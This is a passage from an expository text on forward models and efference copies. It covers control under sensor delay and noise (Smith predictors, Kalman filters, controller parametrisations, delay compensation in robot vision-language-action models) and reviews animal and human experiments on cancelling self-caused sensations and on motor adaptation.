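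Self-caused signals pose a similar problem. Suppose the wrist sensor registers a jolt 80% of the time when the arm brakes and 30% of the time when it does not. These figures show that braking causes jolts, but not which ones. The share of jolts during braking that would not have happened without it could be anywhere from five-eighths to seven-eighths. Nayebi proved that transition probabilities do not in general determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on a particular occasion. These theorems therefore don't guarantee that anyone can recover a way to classify each jolt correctly.

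The memory theorem applies to changes in the body that the agent can't observe directly. Imagine that the walking robot comes to a ditch, and that one of its legs may be weak. With a strong leg it should jump, and with a weak one it should go round. Its sensors give the same readings at the ditch in both cases. If it always reaches the ditch (ρ = 1), the discount is 0.9, a wrong choice costs 1 and its total shortfall is at most 0.1, then η is 0.1/0.9ᵗ for each condition. The least possible separation depends on when the robot reaches the ditch:

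| Step at which it reaches the ditch | Least separation of its memory |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.43 |
| 16 or later | 0 |

A robot that reached the ditch at step 1 could not have learned about its leg, because its observations would have been the same in both conditions. No robot could then keep its shortfall to 0.1, so the figure of 0.78 means only that a robot that did would need its memory to differ by that much between the two conditions. A robot that reached the ditch at step 2 or later could have noticed its body dip on the way. With a separation of 0.75, someone who could read the robot's memory and thought both conditions equally likely could guess the state of the leg correctly at least 87% of the time. Researchers have found information about the body in the memory of trained robot policies.

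The memory has to register the weak leg, but it need not do so as a fact about the robot. If soft ground produced the same dip and also made jumping unwise, a single memory state meaning roughly "do not jump" would serve for both. If going round were almost as good as jumping even with a strong leg, the robot could always go round and would not need to register the leg at all.

Neither theorem requires a model of the controller. The transition function gives the probable result of each action, but contains nothing about which action the agent will choose or how it chooses. A fault in the robot's decision-making could count as a hidden condition, for example if its image processing sometimes slowed down and it then had to walk more carefully. Its memory would have to register the slowdown for the same reason that it has to register the leg. But this requirement comes from the task, and a robot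 whose image processing always ran at the same speed would have no slowdown to register.

Factual self-knowledge is even further from what the theorems require. A robot's memory would have to distinguish being tested from being in use only if the same action had different results in the two situations and doing well depended on the difference. A robot that meets the same ditch on a test track and in a field should cross it the same way in both places. If the track had a harder surface that required a different jump, the memory would need to register only the surface. Other facts about the robot, such as that it is an AI system or that a certain company trained it, are the same under every hidden condition. They can't distinguish one condition from another, so the memory theorem never requires the robot to store them.

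## Delay, noise and the prediction of one's own movement

None of the theorems so far requires a controller to predict its own movements before sensing them. The case for doing so comes from engineering, where feedback controllers act on sensor readings that arrive late and contain errors. *Disruption of State Estimation in the Human Lateral Cerebellum* gives estimates of about 100 to 300 milliseconds for the delay in correcting a movement by sight. According to *The Cerebro-Cerebellum as a Locus of Forward Model*, nerve conduction alone takes about 10 milliseconds in a shrew's walking reflexes and 100 in an elephant's.

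### A late sensor

Suppose the robot arm has to slide its cup along the table to a mark. Let x be the cup's distance from the mark in centimetres, positive to the right. The command u sets the cup's velocity, so

dx/dt = u

A camera measures x, but each reading reaches the program 0.2 seconds late. The simplest rule pushes back in proportion to the latest reading:

u = −k x(t − 0.2)

Without the delay, any positive gain k would bring the cup to the mark, and a larger k would do it faster. With the delay, the loop is stable only if 0.2k is less than π/2, so k must stay below about 7.9.

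At this limit, the cup swings steadily from side to side, with x = sin(ωt). Its velocity is ω cos(ωt), which runs a quarter of a cycle ahead of its position. The rule produces a velocity of −k sin(ω(t − 0.2)). The two match only if ω = k and the delay is a quarter of a cycle, or π/(2k) seconds. With a shorter delay the swings die out, and with a longer one they grow.

With k = 10, a cup that starts at rest 10 cm to the right of the mark swings to 15 cm left of it and then to about 21 cm right of it. For the first 0.2 seconds the camera reading is still 10 cm, so the arm keeps moving left at full speed. By the time a new reading arrives, the cup is 10 cm past the mark.

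Mirkin (2024), in *Time Delays in Control Systems*, gives the general rule that the extra delay a loop can tolerate is its phase margin divided by its crossover frequency. The crossover frequency is the frequency at which a signal returns at its original size after going once round the loop. The phase margin is the further lag, as an angle, that would make the returning signal reinforce itself. For the cup, the crossover frequency is k and the phase margin is π/2. If a loop has several crossover frequencies, the calculation is done for each, and the smallest result is the extra delay the loop can tolerate.

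### Adding up the commands

The program can do better because it knows which commands it has sent. Since u is the cup's velocity, the present position is the last reported position plus the sum of the commands since then:

x(t) = x(t − 0.2) + ∫ u(r) dr, from r = t − 0.2 to r = t

If the last reading was 10 cm and the program has been commanding −30 cm per second for the last 0.2 seconds, the cup has moved 6 cm and is now 4 cm from the mark. The program can use this figure in place of the late reading. The rule then becomes u = −k x(t), as if there were no delay, and any positive k works.

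This sum comes from running an efference copy, the record of recent commands, through a minimal body model. The body model is the single fact that a command of 1 moves the cup at 1 cm per second. The program also needs the length of the delay. Together these make a forward model. It is a used model in the sense defined earlier, because changing the stored fact would change the commands.

The sum covers only the movement the arm itself causes. If a draught pushes the cup at a steady 1 cm per second, the prediction is always 0.2 cm off because it omits the draught's effect during the delay. The cup settles 1/k + 0.2 cm from the mark, and no gain removes the 0.2 cm. Mirkin derives the same limit differently. Against a steady disturbance, the effective gain of this controller cannot exceed 1 divided by the delay, however large k is. An integrator that accumulated the predicted position would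 bring the prediction to zero but still leave the cup 0.2 cm from the mark.

Some recent robots use the same sum. Vision-language-action models are neural networks that turn camera images and instructions into movements. They are slow to run, so they usually produce actions in batches. The robot can carry out one batch while the network computes the next, but it has then moved by the time the new batch starts. *VLASH* (2025) takes the robot's measured state, adds the actions it will carry out before the new batch starts, and gives the network the result. If a joint is at 20 degrees and three actions of 2 degrees each remain, the network plans from 26 degrees. According to *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), this kind of sum suits robots whose actions are changes of position, and is only approximate if the actions set velocities or torques.

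Later systems build on this sum. *FutureRTC* (2026) includes a module that corrects the difference between the summed state and the robot's actual state. *EagleVLA* (2026) objects that the robot's own future state doesn't capture changes in its surroundings, and that the method gets worse as the delay grows. Both systems therefore also predict a representation of the scene after the committed actions, using the prediction of the robot's own movement as an input.

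### The Smith predictor

The engineer Otto Smith published a general version of this idea in 1957. His controller works as follows:

1. It sends each command to the plant and a copy to a model of the plant.
2. The model calculates the outcome without any delay. Call this y₀.
3. A delay line holds the same calculated outcome back for as long as the real feedback takes. Call this yₙ.
4. The controller acts on y − yₙ + y₀, where y is the real, late reading.

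If the model is exact and nothing disturbs the plant, y and yₙ cancel, and the controller acts on y₀, the present outcome. For the sliding cup, y₀ is the sum of all commands so far and yₙ is the sum up to 0.2 seconds ago, so their difference is the sum over the last 0.2 seconds, as before.

With an exact model, the delay no longer affects stability, so a designer can choose the gains as if there were no delay. The controller still cannot respond to a disturbance until its effects appear in the sensor signal. Wonham counts Smith's scheme among those that incorporate an internal model, but Smith's model represents the plant, while the one in Wonham's theorem represents the exosystem.

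### When the model is wrong

Wafi (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation*, calculated that a controller with an inaccurate model behaves exactly as if it were controlling the delay-free model plus E, where E is the difference between the real plant with its real delay and the model with its assumed delay. If the plant and the model are each stable on their own, the loop stays stable as long as the error signal created by E shrinks at every frequency each time it goes round the loop.

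For the sliding cup, an error in the assumed motor strength is fairly harmless. Suppose the cup moves at b times the commanded velocity, but the program uses b = 1. If the program uses the correct delay, every positive k still works as long as b is between 0 and 2. This fits Mirkin's analysis of the same loop, in which the gain margin falls towards 2 as k grows but never below it.

Errors in the assumed delay are more dangerous. The program is set for a delay of 0.2 seconds. Mirkin's figures imply that with k just under 14.9, the loop remains stable until the real delay reaches about 0.48 seconds. Just above that gain, a delay of about 0.33 seconds destabilises it, and so does a shorter-than-assumed delay of about 0.09 seconds. The tolerance shrinks towards zero as k grows. Mirkin also gives a simple guarantee, which for this loop means that an error of less than 1/k seconds is always safe.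 At k = 100, the guarantee applies only if the assumed delay is less than a hundredth of a second off.

Prediction permits faster control, but faster control requires a more accurate model of the delay. The delay in a robot arm's camera or a person's nerves is a property of the body, so it belongs in the body model along with the strength of the motors.

Smith's original scheme also fails for most plants that are unstable without control, such as a stick balanced on end, because an instability can keep growing hidden inside the loop. Cao, Cowan and Freudenberg (2022), in *Optimal Estimation with Sensor Delay*, point out that the cerebellum therefore could not keep a person upright as a Smith predictor, though some neuroscientists think it may work like one when a person reaches for something.

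The remedy is to start each prediction from the latest reading and calculate forward over the delay alone. Suppose a tilt x grows by itself at a rate a, so that dx/dt = ax + u, and the sensor is τ seconds late. Then

x(t) = e^(aτ) x(t − τ) + ∫ e^(a(t − r)) u(r) dr, from r = t − τ to r = t

The first term is what the old tilt would have become with no commands, and the integral adds the effect of each command since. With a = 2 and a delay of 0.2 seconds, a reported tilt of 1 degree would have grown to about 1.5 degrees by now if the controller had done nothing. This predictor works for both stable and unstable plants, but it also requires knowing a.

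### Noise

Prediction helps a controller with noisy sensors even when there is no delay. Averaging several readings reduces the noise, but the older readings show where the cup used to be. To combine them with the newest one, the program has to estimate how far the cup has moved since they were taken.

The standard method for linear systems is the Kalman filter. It keeps a running estimate of the state, x̂, and updates it at every step in two stages. It predicts the new state from the old estimate and the last command:

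m = Ax̂ + Bu

It then corrects the prediction with the new reading, y:

new x̂ = m + L(y − Cm)

The terms have the following meanings:

- A describes how the state changes by itself in one step.
- u is the last command, and B converts it into the movement it should have caused.
- C gives the reading to expect in a given state, so Cm is the expected reading and y − Cm is the prediction error.
- L, the Kalman gain, sets how far the estimate moves towards the new reading.

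The efference copy enters through the term Bu: u is the copy of the command, and B is the part of the body model that says what such a command does. For a single variable, the best gain is

L = VC / (C²V + R)

where V is the variance of the prediction's error, and R is the variance of the sensor's noise. Variance is the average squared size of an error. A noisy sensor makes R large and L small, so the filter relies mostly on its prediction.

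Suppose the program controls the sliding cup in steps of 0.1 seconds, and the camera is now prompt but noisy. The cup stays put unless something moves it, so A = 1. A command of 1 cm per second moves it 0.1 cm in one step, so B = 0.1. The camera measures position directly, so C = 1, and its noise has a variance of 2. The old estimate is 10 cm with a variance of 1, and the last command was −30 cm per second. One step of the filter goes like this:

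1. The predicted position is 10 + 0.1 × (−30) = 7 cm.
2. Random draughts add a variance of 1 at each step, so the variance of the prediction is 1 + 1 = 2.
3. The gain is 2/(2 + 2) = 0.5.
4. The camera reads 8 cm, so the prediction error is 1 cm.
5. The new estimate is 7 + 0.5 × 1 = 7.5 cm, and its variance is (1 − 0.5) × 2 = 1.

If the filter left out Bu, it would predict 10 cm and its estimate would be 9. If the cup kept moving at the same speed, the estimate would lag behind it by 3 cm on average. A filter without access to the commands could instead treat the arm's movements as random. If the commands were equally likely to be 30 cm per second to the left or to the right, and changed unpredictably, the best linear filter without them would have an error variance of about 1.7, compared with 2 for the camera alone and 1 for a filter that receives the commands. The efference copy therefore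 provides about 70% of the benefit of filtering in this example. It would matter less if the cup moved steadily, because the program could then estimate the cup's speed from the readings.

With a perfect sensor, R is zero and L is 1, so the new estimate equals the reading and Bu cancels out. Estimation therefore does not need a forward model when a sensor measures everything relevant accurately and without delay.

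In many bodies, sensory signals are both delayed and noisy. Cao and colleagues extended the Kalman filter to this case. They found that the best balance between prediction and sensor readings can be calculated as if there were no delay, provided the filter also contains a good enough approximation of the delay. A slightly modified version of their controller closely resembles a Smith predictor. They think experimenters may not be able to tell which of the two a brain uses.

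### Beliefs and the last action

The same reasoning applies when the state is not a number, and the agent has to keep a probability for each possible state. Let b(s) be the probability it gives to state s before acting. It takes action a and observes o. The updated probability of a state s′ is

b′(s′) = η · O(o | s′) · Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

where the sum runs over the old states s. T is the transition function from the theorems about learning agents, and O(o | s′) is the probability of the observation in the new state. The constant η makes the new probabilities add up to 1. T has the same role as A and B in the Kalman filter, and the update needs the agent's own last action.

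Suppose the gripper that secures a cup seven times in ten also has a touch sensor. The sensor registers contact 90% of the time when the gripper holds the cup and 20% of the time when it does not. If the arm has just closed its gripper and the sensor registers contact, the probability that it holds the cup is

(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 0.91

If the arm has only waited with the gripper open, the same contact signal is a false alarm and the probability is 0. An arm that had no record of whether it had closed the gripper, and treated both possibilities as equally likely, would calculate a probability of about 0.71.

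The update requires a record of what the agent did, but not of how it chose to do it. It therefore needs a body model and a way to allow for self-caused signals, but not a controller model. The record need not be separate. If the sliding cup's program always uses the rule u = −3x̂, its prediction Ax̂ + Bu equals x̂ − 0.3x̂, or 0.7x̂, so a programmer could store 0.7 and delete the line that copies the command. The 0.7 depends on both the controller's rule and the motor, and would have to change if either did, but nobody could tell from it alone how much was due to each. An agent that chooses at random between actions does need a separate record of which one it took.

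### Does every stabilising controller predict?

*Every stabilizing dead-time controller has an observer-predictor-based structure* (Mirkin and Raskin, 2003) shows that every controller that stabilises a linear system with a single delay in the feedback loop can be written as an estimator combined with a predictor. It concludes that predicting the state is a fundamental concept for systems with delay. This seems to make prediction necessary, not just advantageous. Yet the rule u = −5x(t − 0.2) stabilises the sliding cup, and a program that follows it keeps no record of its commands and does not calculate the cup's present position.

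The explanation depends on what "can be written as" means, which is easiest to see in an example without a delay. Control engineers use the letter s for "the rate of change of". The tilting cup used to illustrate the internal model principle obeys dx/dt = −x + u when a = b = 1 and there is no wind. In the engineers' notation this is (s + 1)x = u, so the plant multiplies the command u by P = 1/(s + 1) to give the tilt x. The controller multiplies the error, which is the target minus the reading, by a factor C to give the command.

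For a stable plant P, every linear controller that stabilises the loop has the form

C = Q / (1 − PQ)

for some stable Q, and every stable Q gives a stabilising controller. (A few technical conditions exclude loops whose equations have no solution.) "Stabilises" here means internally stabilises, so that no signal anywhere in the loop can grow without limit. Engineers call this the Youla or Youla–Kučera parametrisation. It is the best-known description of these controllers, according to *An Input-Output Parametrization of Stabilizing Controllers* (2019).

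To prove this for a stable plant P, take a stabilising controller C and define Q = C/(1 + PC). Q is the command's closed-loop response to the target, so it must be stable, and substituting it into the formula gives back C. Conversely, if P and Q are stable, all the closed-loop responses are sums and products of P and Q, so they are stable too.

Rearranging the formula puts a copy of the plant inside the controller:

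u = Q × (target − (reading − Pu))

The controller runs a copy of its command through P, subtracts the predicted outcome from the reading, and responds to the difference. This looks exactly like a forward model with an efference copy, and it applies to every stabilising controller.

It also applies to a plain gain. If C = 9, then Q = 9(s + 1)/(s + 10). The factor s + 1 in Q inverts the plant model, and the diagram reduces to multiplying the error by 9. If a technician installs a motor twice as strong, the plant becomes 2/(s + 1), and the same gain of 9 still stabilises it. The formula now gives Q = 9(s + 1)/(s + 19), and the redrawn controller contains a model of the stronger motor, although the program has not changed. An analyst can redraw the same gain to contain a model of any stable plant that it stabilises.

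The model in the formula is therefore attributable, in the sense used earlier, but the formula does not show that anything in the controller uses it. *Realization, Internal Stability, and Controller Synthesis* (2020) derives the Youla form and several other ways of drawing the same controllers from a single condition. The theorem about delay likewise covers the plain rule u = −5x(t − 0.2) by adding a predictor to the diagram and compensating for it elsewhere.

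Mirkin gives a better reason to take prediction seriously. When there is a delay, commands whose effects have not yet appeared are part of the system's state, because they are needed to work out what will happen next. A controller that responds to the whole state must therefore respond to its own recent commands. For the sliding cup, with a command every 0.05 seconds, the controller must add a multiple of each of the last four commands to a multiple of the reading. With a single delay, the right multiples make the sum a prediction. Mirkin notes that with several different delays, the corresponding formula may be hard to interpret as a prediction, though it still works.

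If a controller performs well despite a delay, some prediction can be recovered from its commands. Suppose a controller produces u = −20x(t) although its camera is 0.2 seconds late. Anyone who knows the factor 20 can divide the command by −20 and get the cup's position before the camera reports it. The controller must have computed that position in some form, but it could have done so from past readings and its own fixed rule, without a separate list of commands or a stored model of the motor.

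Learning doesn't always produce a recognisable model of the body either. *World Statistics Drive Learning of Cerebellar Internal Models in Adaptive Feedback Control* simulates the reflex that moves the eyes to follow a moving scene, using an adaptive filter whose function was not decided in advance. After training, the filter resembled the mechanics of the eye less than it resembled a lag compensator, a generic device that adjusts a loop's response to slow and fast signals. The researchers caution that their simplified model does not settle what the cerebellum does.

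### Managing without prediction

A controller can often do without prediction if its delays are short compared with the time the movement takes. With k = 1, the sliding cup takes about a second to cover most of the distance to the mark, and the plain rule tolerates a delay of up to 1.57 seconds. Wafi reports a similar result for a neural network that learned by trial and error to control a valve. The network trained on a simulation with no delay and received only the measured output, the error and the running total of the error, so it had no past commands to add up. The simulated plant took about 156 seconds to complete most of its response to a command. The network coped with delays of up to about 20 seconds and did worse with longer ones.

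Moving slowly has the same effect as shortening the delay. Elephants, with their long nerve delays, move more slowly than shrews. A robot with a slow neural network can stop after each batch of actions and wait for the next, as many do, though the pauses are long.

Mechanics that are stable by themselves help in another way. The tilting cup rights itself, with dx/dt = −x + u. If the gain is less than 1, the loop is stable however late the sensor is, because the late correction is always weaker than the cup's own tendency to return. But such a gain controls the cup weakly, reducing the tilt caused by a steady breeze by less than half. With a gain above 1, stability again depends on the delay. If the tilt sensor is 0.2 seconds late, the gain must stay below about 8.5, so the gain of 9 that worked earlier would now make the cup swing more and more widely. Wafi proves that a loop with a learned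 controller is likewise stable at any delay if the plant is stable and the network's commands change gently enough with the state.

If an unstable body's tilt grows at a rate a, control in proportion to the tilt works only if the delay is less than 1/a seconds, according to Mirkin's analysis. Using the rate of change of the tilt as well raises the limit to 2/a. For a body with a = 2, these limits are half a second and one second. As the delay approaches them, only a narrow range of gains works. A predictor can stabilise the body at longer delays, but it needs accurate values for a, the effect of its commands and the length of the delay, because errors in the predicted tilt grow along with the tilt itself.

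## Forward models and efference copies in animals

A controller with fast sensors or slow movements can often work without predicting the effects of its own commands, so only experiments can show whether animals make such predictions. Biologists first looked for them to explain how an animal distinguishes sensory signals caused by its own actions from those with other causes, not to explain how it copes with delay.

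According to Webb's *Neural mechanisms for prediction* (2004), Descartes was perhaps the first to point out that the world seems to move when something else moves the eye, but not when we move the eye ourselves. Purkinje and Helmholtz usually get the credit for suggesting that the nervous system copies the command to the eye and uses the copy to interpret the image.

### The experiments of 1950

Many animals turn to follow a moving scene, which keeps the image steady on their eyes. Biologists call this reflex the optomotor response. A fly inside a striped drum turns when the drum turns. If the drum is still and the fly starts to turn left, it sees the stripes sweep to the right. The reflex should then turn it back, yet flies turn without difficulty.

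Von Holst and Mittelstaedt (1950), in *Das Reafferenzprinzip*, tried to explain this. They tested whether the fly switches the reflex off whenever it turns of its own accord. They rotated a fly's head 180 degrees about the long axis of its body, which reversed the direction in which it saw the stripes move. If the reflex were off during voluntary turns, the reversal would not affect those turns. Instead, once the fly began to move in either direction, it kept circling.

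They proposed that the fly's motor centre sends a copy of each command to its visual centre, where the copy cancels the image motion that the turn should produce. When the fly's head is reversed, the image moves the opposite way, so the copy adds to the visual signal and the reflex turns the fly further in the same direction.

Roger Sperry reached a similar conclusion in the United States in the same year. Fukutomi and Carlson (2020) recount in *A History of Corollary Discharge* that he rotated one eye of a swellfish by 180 degrees and covered the other with foil, and the fish circled too. Destroying the part of the midbrain that received signals from the rotated eye stopped the circling, while removing the balance organs, the forebrain or the cerebellum made no difference. Sperry called the internal signal a corollary discharge, meaning a direct consequence of the motor command.

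Hershberger (2023) distinguishes the fact that acting changes what an animal senses from the hypothesis that the animal uses a copy of the command to handle that change. People often confuse the two.

### An explanation without a copy

According to Heisenberg and Wolf (1979), in *On the Fine Structure of Yaw Torque in Visual Flight Orientation*, Mittelstaedt himself pointed out in 1951 that the fly's behaviour did not require an efference copy. The fly's own tendency to turn could simply add to the reflex.

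Suppose this tendency alone would turn the fly at c degrees per second, and the reflex adds k times the speed at which the image moves. When the fly turns at speed v in a still drum, the image moves at −v, so

v = c − kv, which gives v = c / (1 + k)

If k is 4 and c is 100, the fly turns at 20 degrees per second. The reflex slows the turn but does not stop it. If the same fly had no tendency to turn, it would follow a drum moving at 10 degrees per second by turning at 8 degrees per second. Reversing the fly's head changes the sign of the reflex, and the equation becomes v = c + kv. Any turn then produces a stronger push in the same direction, and the fly spins as fast as it can.

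The rotated-head experiment therefore rules out a reflex that is simply switched off, but it does not show that an efference copy exists. Heisenberg and Wolf found better evidence by controlling what a fruit fly saw while it tried to turn. They glued the fly to a meter that measured its turning force, or torque, and used a motor to move its surroundings. Flying fruit flies often turn in sudden jerks, and the meter recorded each attempt as a spike of torque lasting about half a second.

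During a spike, the flies did not respond to visual motion in the direction that their own turn would have caused. Motion in the opposite direction produced a fast, vigorous turn. Mittelstaedt's simple addition would have left the reflex working in both directions, and a complete shutdown would have stopped it in both. The flies must have had some internal signal about the direction of the turn. That signal might only have blocked the response to motion in one direction, without any prediction of how much motion to expect.

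### Recording the internal signal

When a neuron responds less during movement, the cause may be sensory feedback from the movement rather than a copy of the command. Fukutomi and Carlson describe visual neurons in crayfish that stopped responding to moving objects when the animal moved its eyes, and also when an experimenter moved them. There was no command when the experimenter moved the eyes, so sensory feedback must have been responsible, and it could also explain the effect when the animal moved its own eyes.

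A better test is to block the movement while the animal continues to issue the command. Any remaining effect must then come from inside the nervous system. James Poulet and Berthold Hedwig did this with field crickets. A male cricket sings by rubbing its forewings together. The sound exceeds 100 decibels at the source, and the cricket's ears are on its front legs. Their experiments went as follows:

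1. They recorded from hearing neurons while crickets sang. The neurons responded to the song, but less strongly than to 100-decibel sounds when the cricket was at rest.
2. They removed one forewing, so that the other moved silently. The neurons still received inhibition in time with its movement.
3. They cut the motor and sensory nerves, except those from the ears. The inhibition continued in time with the song commands, although the wings no longer moved.

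In 2006 they identified a neuron responsible for the inhibition. Making it fire reduced the hearing neurons' responses, and silencing it during song removed the inhibition. The neuron takes no part in generating the song.

The cricket's signal is timed to match the sound of each wing stroke, but Webb notes that its strength apparently does not vary with the size of the stroke. The signal is also not a general-purpose representation of the wings. Singing can disturb the wind-sensitive organs at the cricket's rear as well, but *Corollary discharge inhibition of wind-sensitive cercal giant interneurons* (2014) found that activating the neuron that mutes hearing had no effect on a wind-sensitive neuron. Inhibition reaches the wind sense earlier, as the wings open, so a separate pathway must carry it. The cricket appears to have a separately timed signal for each sense, although a single model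 of the wings could have served both.

Kim, Fenk and colleagues (2016), in *Direction-specific silencing of the Drosophila gaze stabilization system*, recorded from nine fly cells that contribute to the optomotor response. Motor-related inputs silence such cells during rapid turns, and the size of the input varied systematically from cell to cell, which a single switch acting equally on all nine would not produce. Researchers still do not know the whole circuit, and in 2022 *Multiple mechanisms mediate the suppression of motion vision during escape maneuvers* described the neural basis of von Holst and Mittelstaedt's proposal as still largely elusive.

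The brain can account for a self-caused signal without weakening it. When a person's eyes smoothly follow a passing car, the background sweeps across the retina, and the person must not react as if the scene were moving. According to *Multiple mechanisms of response suppression to self-induced sensation during pursuit eye movements* (2025), it is less clear whether the brain weakens the visual signal itself. It could instead combine the signal with an estimate of the eyes' speed to work out where things are.

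### How electric fish learn to cancel their own pulses

African fish called mormyrids emit brief electric pulses from an organ near the tail. They have three kinds of electric sense, and Fukutomi and Carlson explain that the command to emit a pulse affects each one differently.

| Use of the sense | The fish's own pulse | Effect of the signal from the command |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting other fishes' pulses | Noise | Blocks the response |
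| Sensing objects that distort the pulse | Useful signal | Strengthens responses about 6 to 11 milliseconds after the command |
| Detecting weak electric fields from prey | Noise | Subtracts the expected response |

The second use fits *Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution* (2021), which argues that self-caused input is a central part of perception and not merely a disturbance to remove.

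Subtraction is necessary in the third case because the fish's own pulse disturbs the prey-detecting receptors for about 100 milliseconds. If the fish blocked all input for that long after each pulse, it would often miss its prey. The neuroscientist Curtis Bell discovered how the fish avoids this. He paralysed a fish with a drug, which stopped the pulses but not the commands for them. Each time the fish issued a command, he delivered an artificial pulse.

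At first, neurons in the electric-sense area of the brain responded with a complex pattern of faster and slower firing. After several minutes of pairing, the response was much smaller. When Bell then stopped the artificial pulses, the neurons responded to the command alone, in a pattern that was roughly the inverse of the original response. This "negative image" gradually faded because there was no longer a pulse to cancel.

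The learning depends on connections that carry signals related to the command. Their strengths change in a way that opposes whatever regularly follows the command. Suppose a neuron initially fires 10 extra spikes per second at some moment after each command, and each pairing removes 1% of the remaining response. After 300 pairings, only about 0.5 extra spikes per second remain. If the experimenter then removes the pulse, the firing rate at that moment falls about 9.5 spikes per second below normal, because the cancelling signal is still there.

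Webb points out that people use "efference copy" for both the input and the output of a forward model. The input is the copied command, and the output is the negative image, a prediction of what the fish will sense. Turning the command into the prediction is the difficult part, and many discussions leave it out.

Bell's fish learned to cancel a pulse that came from laboratory equipment. Its circuit predicts the signal that regularly follows a command, whether the fish's body or something else produces it. Longtin (2019), in *Learning to generalize*, says that nervous systems that separate self-caused signals from others create "an internal model of the world". In the prey-detecting circuit, that model covers only a single electrical disturbance, and the circuit does not need to store the shape of the fish or the position of its tail.

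The prediction can still extend beyond the conditions in which the fish learned it. Earlier studies had used low, regular pulse rates, but a fish emits pulses much faster when it explores or flees. When pulses come more than ten times a second, a new disturbance begins before the last one has ended. In *Generalization of learned responses in the mormyrid electrosensory lobe*, Dempsey, Abbott and Sawtell (2019) found that cancellation learned at low rates was also accurate at high ones. They tested only sudden changes from low to high rates.

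These experiments are strong evidence that nervous systems distinguish self-caused signals from others. Researchers have recorded the internal signal in animals that could not move, and in the cricket they have switched the neuron responsible for it on and off.

### Whether insects need forward models

It is less clear how many of these circuits deserve to be called forward models. Webb proposes three things to look for in the effect of a motor command on a sense:

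1. It acts specifically on signals that matter to the animal's behaviour.
2. Its timing and size match the expected feedback.
3. It changes when the link between action and sensation changes.

The cricket's hearing neuron meets the first condition and the timing part of the second, while the electric fish's prey-detecting circuit meets all three. Webb leaves open whether insects have anything comparable. She mentions crickets that can adjust the direction of their escape after an injury, but only if they have first moved about freely and experienced the results.

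Insects may also need prediction less, because their feedback is often much faster than vertebrates', sometimes taking only about a millisecond. Webb stresses that even an animal with a forward model may not be able to use it for planning. Predicting the effect of a command already sent is simpler than trying out several commands before choosing one.

### Touch and the unseen hand

People also discount sensations they cause, which is why it is hard to tickle oneself. In the late 1990s, Sarah-Jayne Blakemore, Daniel Wolpert and Chris Frith tested whether this depends on an accurate prediction. A volunteer moved one robot with the left hand, and a second robot copied the movement, stroking a piece of foam across the volunteer's right palm. Volunteers rated the touch as more ticklish as the experimenters increased the second robot's delay, up to 200 milliseconds. They also rated it as more ticklish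 when the foam moved at an angle to the left hand's movement.

These changes would not have mattered if moving the left hand simply dulled all touch, so the brain must have expected a touch at a particular time and in a particular direction. But the expectation covered both the body and the link between the robots, much as the fish's negative image covered an artificial pulse.

A forward model of the limb should help a person keep track of a hand they cannot see. Wolpert, Ghahramani and Jordan (1995), in *An Internal Model for Sensorimotor Integration*, tested this with eight men, who made 300 movements each. On each trial, the man saw his arm for two seconds before the light went out. He then moved his hand slowly to the left or right until he heard a tone. During the movement, a motor assisted the hand with a force of 3 newtons, resisted it with the same force or did nothing. Afterwards,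 he used his other hand to move a cursor to where he thought his unseen thumb was.

The men overestimated how far they had moved. The average error grew to 0.9 centimetres after one second and then slowly declined. The variance of their estimates rose during the first second and levelled off at about 2 square centimetres. Assistive force from the motor increased the overestimate and resistive force reduced it, but neither affected the variance.

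Wolpert and colleagues reproduced this pattern with a Kalman filter, which combines a forward model's predictions with sensory readings. The filter's initial estimate of the hand's position is accurate, so at first it gives the forward model's predictions a lot of weight. If the forward model slightly overestimates the effect of force, the error accumulates. As the estimate becomes less certain, the filter gives more weight to the arm's sense of position, and the error stops growing. Simpler models that used only motor commands or only sensory readings did not reproduce the rise and fall.

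This is good evidence that people combine a prediction with what they feel, but less direct evidence about an efference copy. The researchers chose the overestimate of force to match people's overshoot. Their forward model also receives the total force on the hand, including the motor's push, which no copy of the person's command would contain. According to the filter model, people must have sensed the push and included it in the prediction.

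*Disruption of State Estimation in the Human Lateral Cerebellum* later reported that magnetic stimulation over the cerebellum made people reach as if their hand were where it had been roughly 140 milliseconds earlier. Other evidence comes from grip. Bhushan and Shadmehr (1999), in *Computational nature of human adaptive control during learning of reaching movements*, cite a finding that when people hold a small object between their fingers, their grip tightens and loosens in step with the load. A grip that relied on feedback alone would lag behind the load.

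### Reaching through a force field

Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi (1994), in *Adaptive Representation of Dynamics during Learning of a Motor Task*, studied how people learn when their arm begins to respond differently. Eight people held the handle of a robot arm and reached for targets 10 centimetres away. The robot pushed the hand with a force that depended on the hand's velocity. For example, a hand moving to the right at half a metre per second met a force of about 5 newtons against its motion and nearly 6 newtons at right angles to it.

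The field severely distorted the first reaches, but over the course of 1,000 movements the paths became almost as straight as they had been without it. On some reaches during training, the researchers switched the field off without warning. The hand then followed a curve that was approximately a mirror image of its path when it had first met the field, because people were pushing against a force they expected but that was no longer there. Merely stiffening their arms would not have produced this curve.

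The after-effects also appeared when the volunteers reached in a part of the workspace where they had never felt the field, which a memorized list of places and forces would not have covered. The pattern of transfer fitted the angles of the joints and the pull of the muscles better than the position of the hand in space.

Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi called this an internal model, but they meant an inverse model, which gives the command that will produce a desired movement. This is the reverse of a forward model and much closer to a policy. People in the experiment learned to send commands suited to the new forces, but they may have done so without first predicting the result of each command.

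### The dispute over adaptation

According to a common theory of this learning, the brain corrects its forward model after an error and uses the corrected model to plan the next movement. Hadjiosif, Krakauer and Haith (2021), in *Did We Get Sensorimotor Adaptation Wrong?*, propose that the error instead changes the policy directly. If a reach lands to the left, the brain would shift the next command to the right without using a forward model to work out why.

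The two theories usually make very similar predictions. To distinguish them, Hadjiosif and colleagues ran three experiments with 47 people, using feedback that swapped left and right. Suppose the hand goes 2 degrees to the right of the target, so the cursor appears 2 degrees to the left. A policy that automatically corrects half of the visible error moves the hand another degree to the right, which increases the error to 3 degrees. The next correction increases it to 4.5 degrees. With normal feedback, the same rule would have reduced the error from 2 degrees to 1 and then to 0.5. A forward model that learned from the mirrored cursor should eventually predict the reversal, which would let the brain plan better movements.

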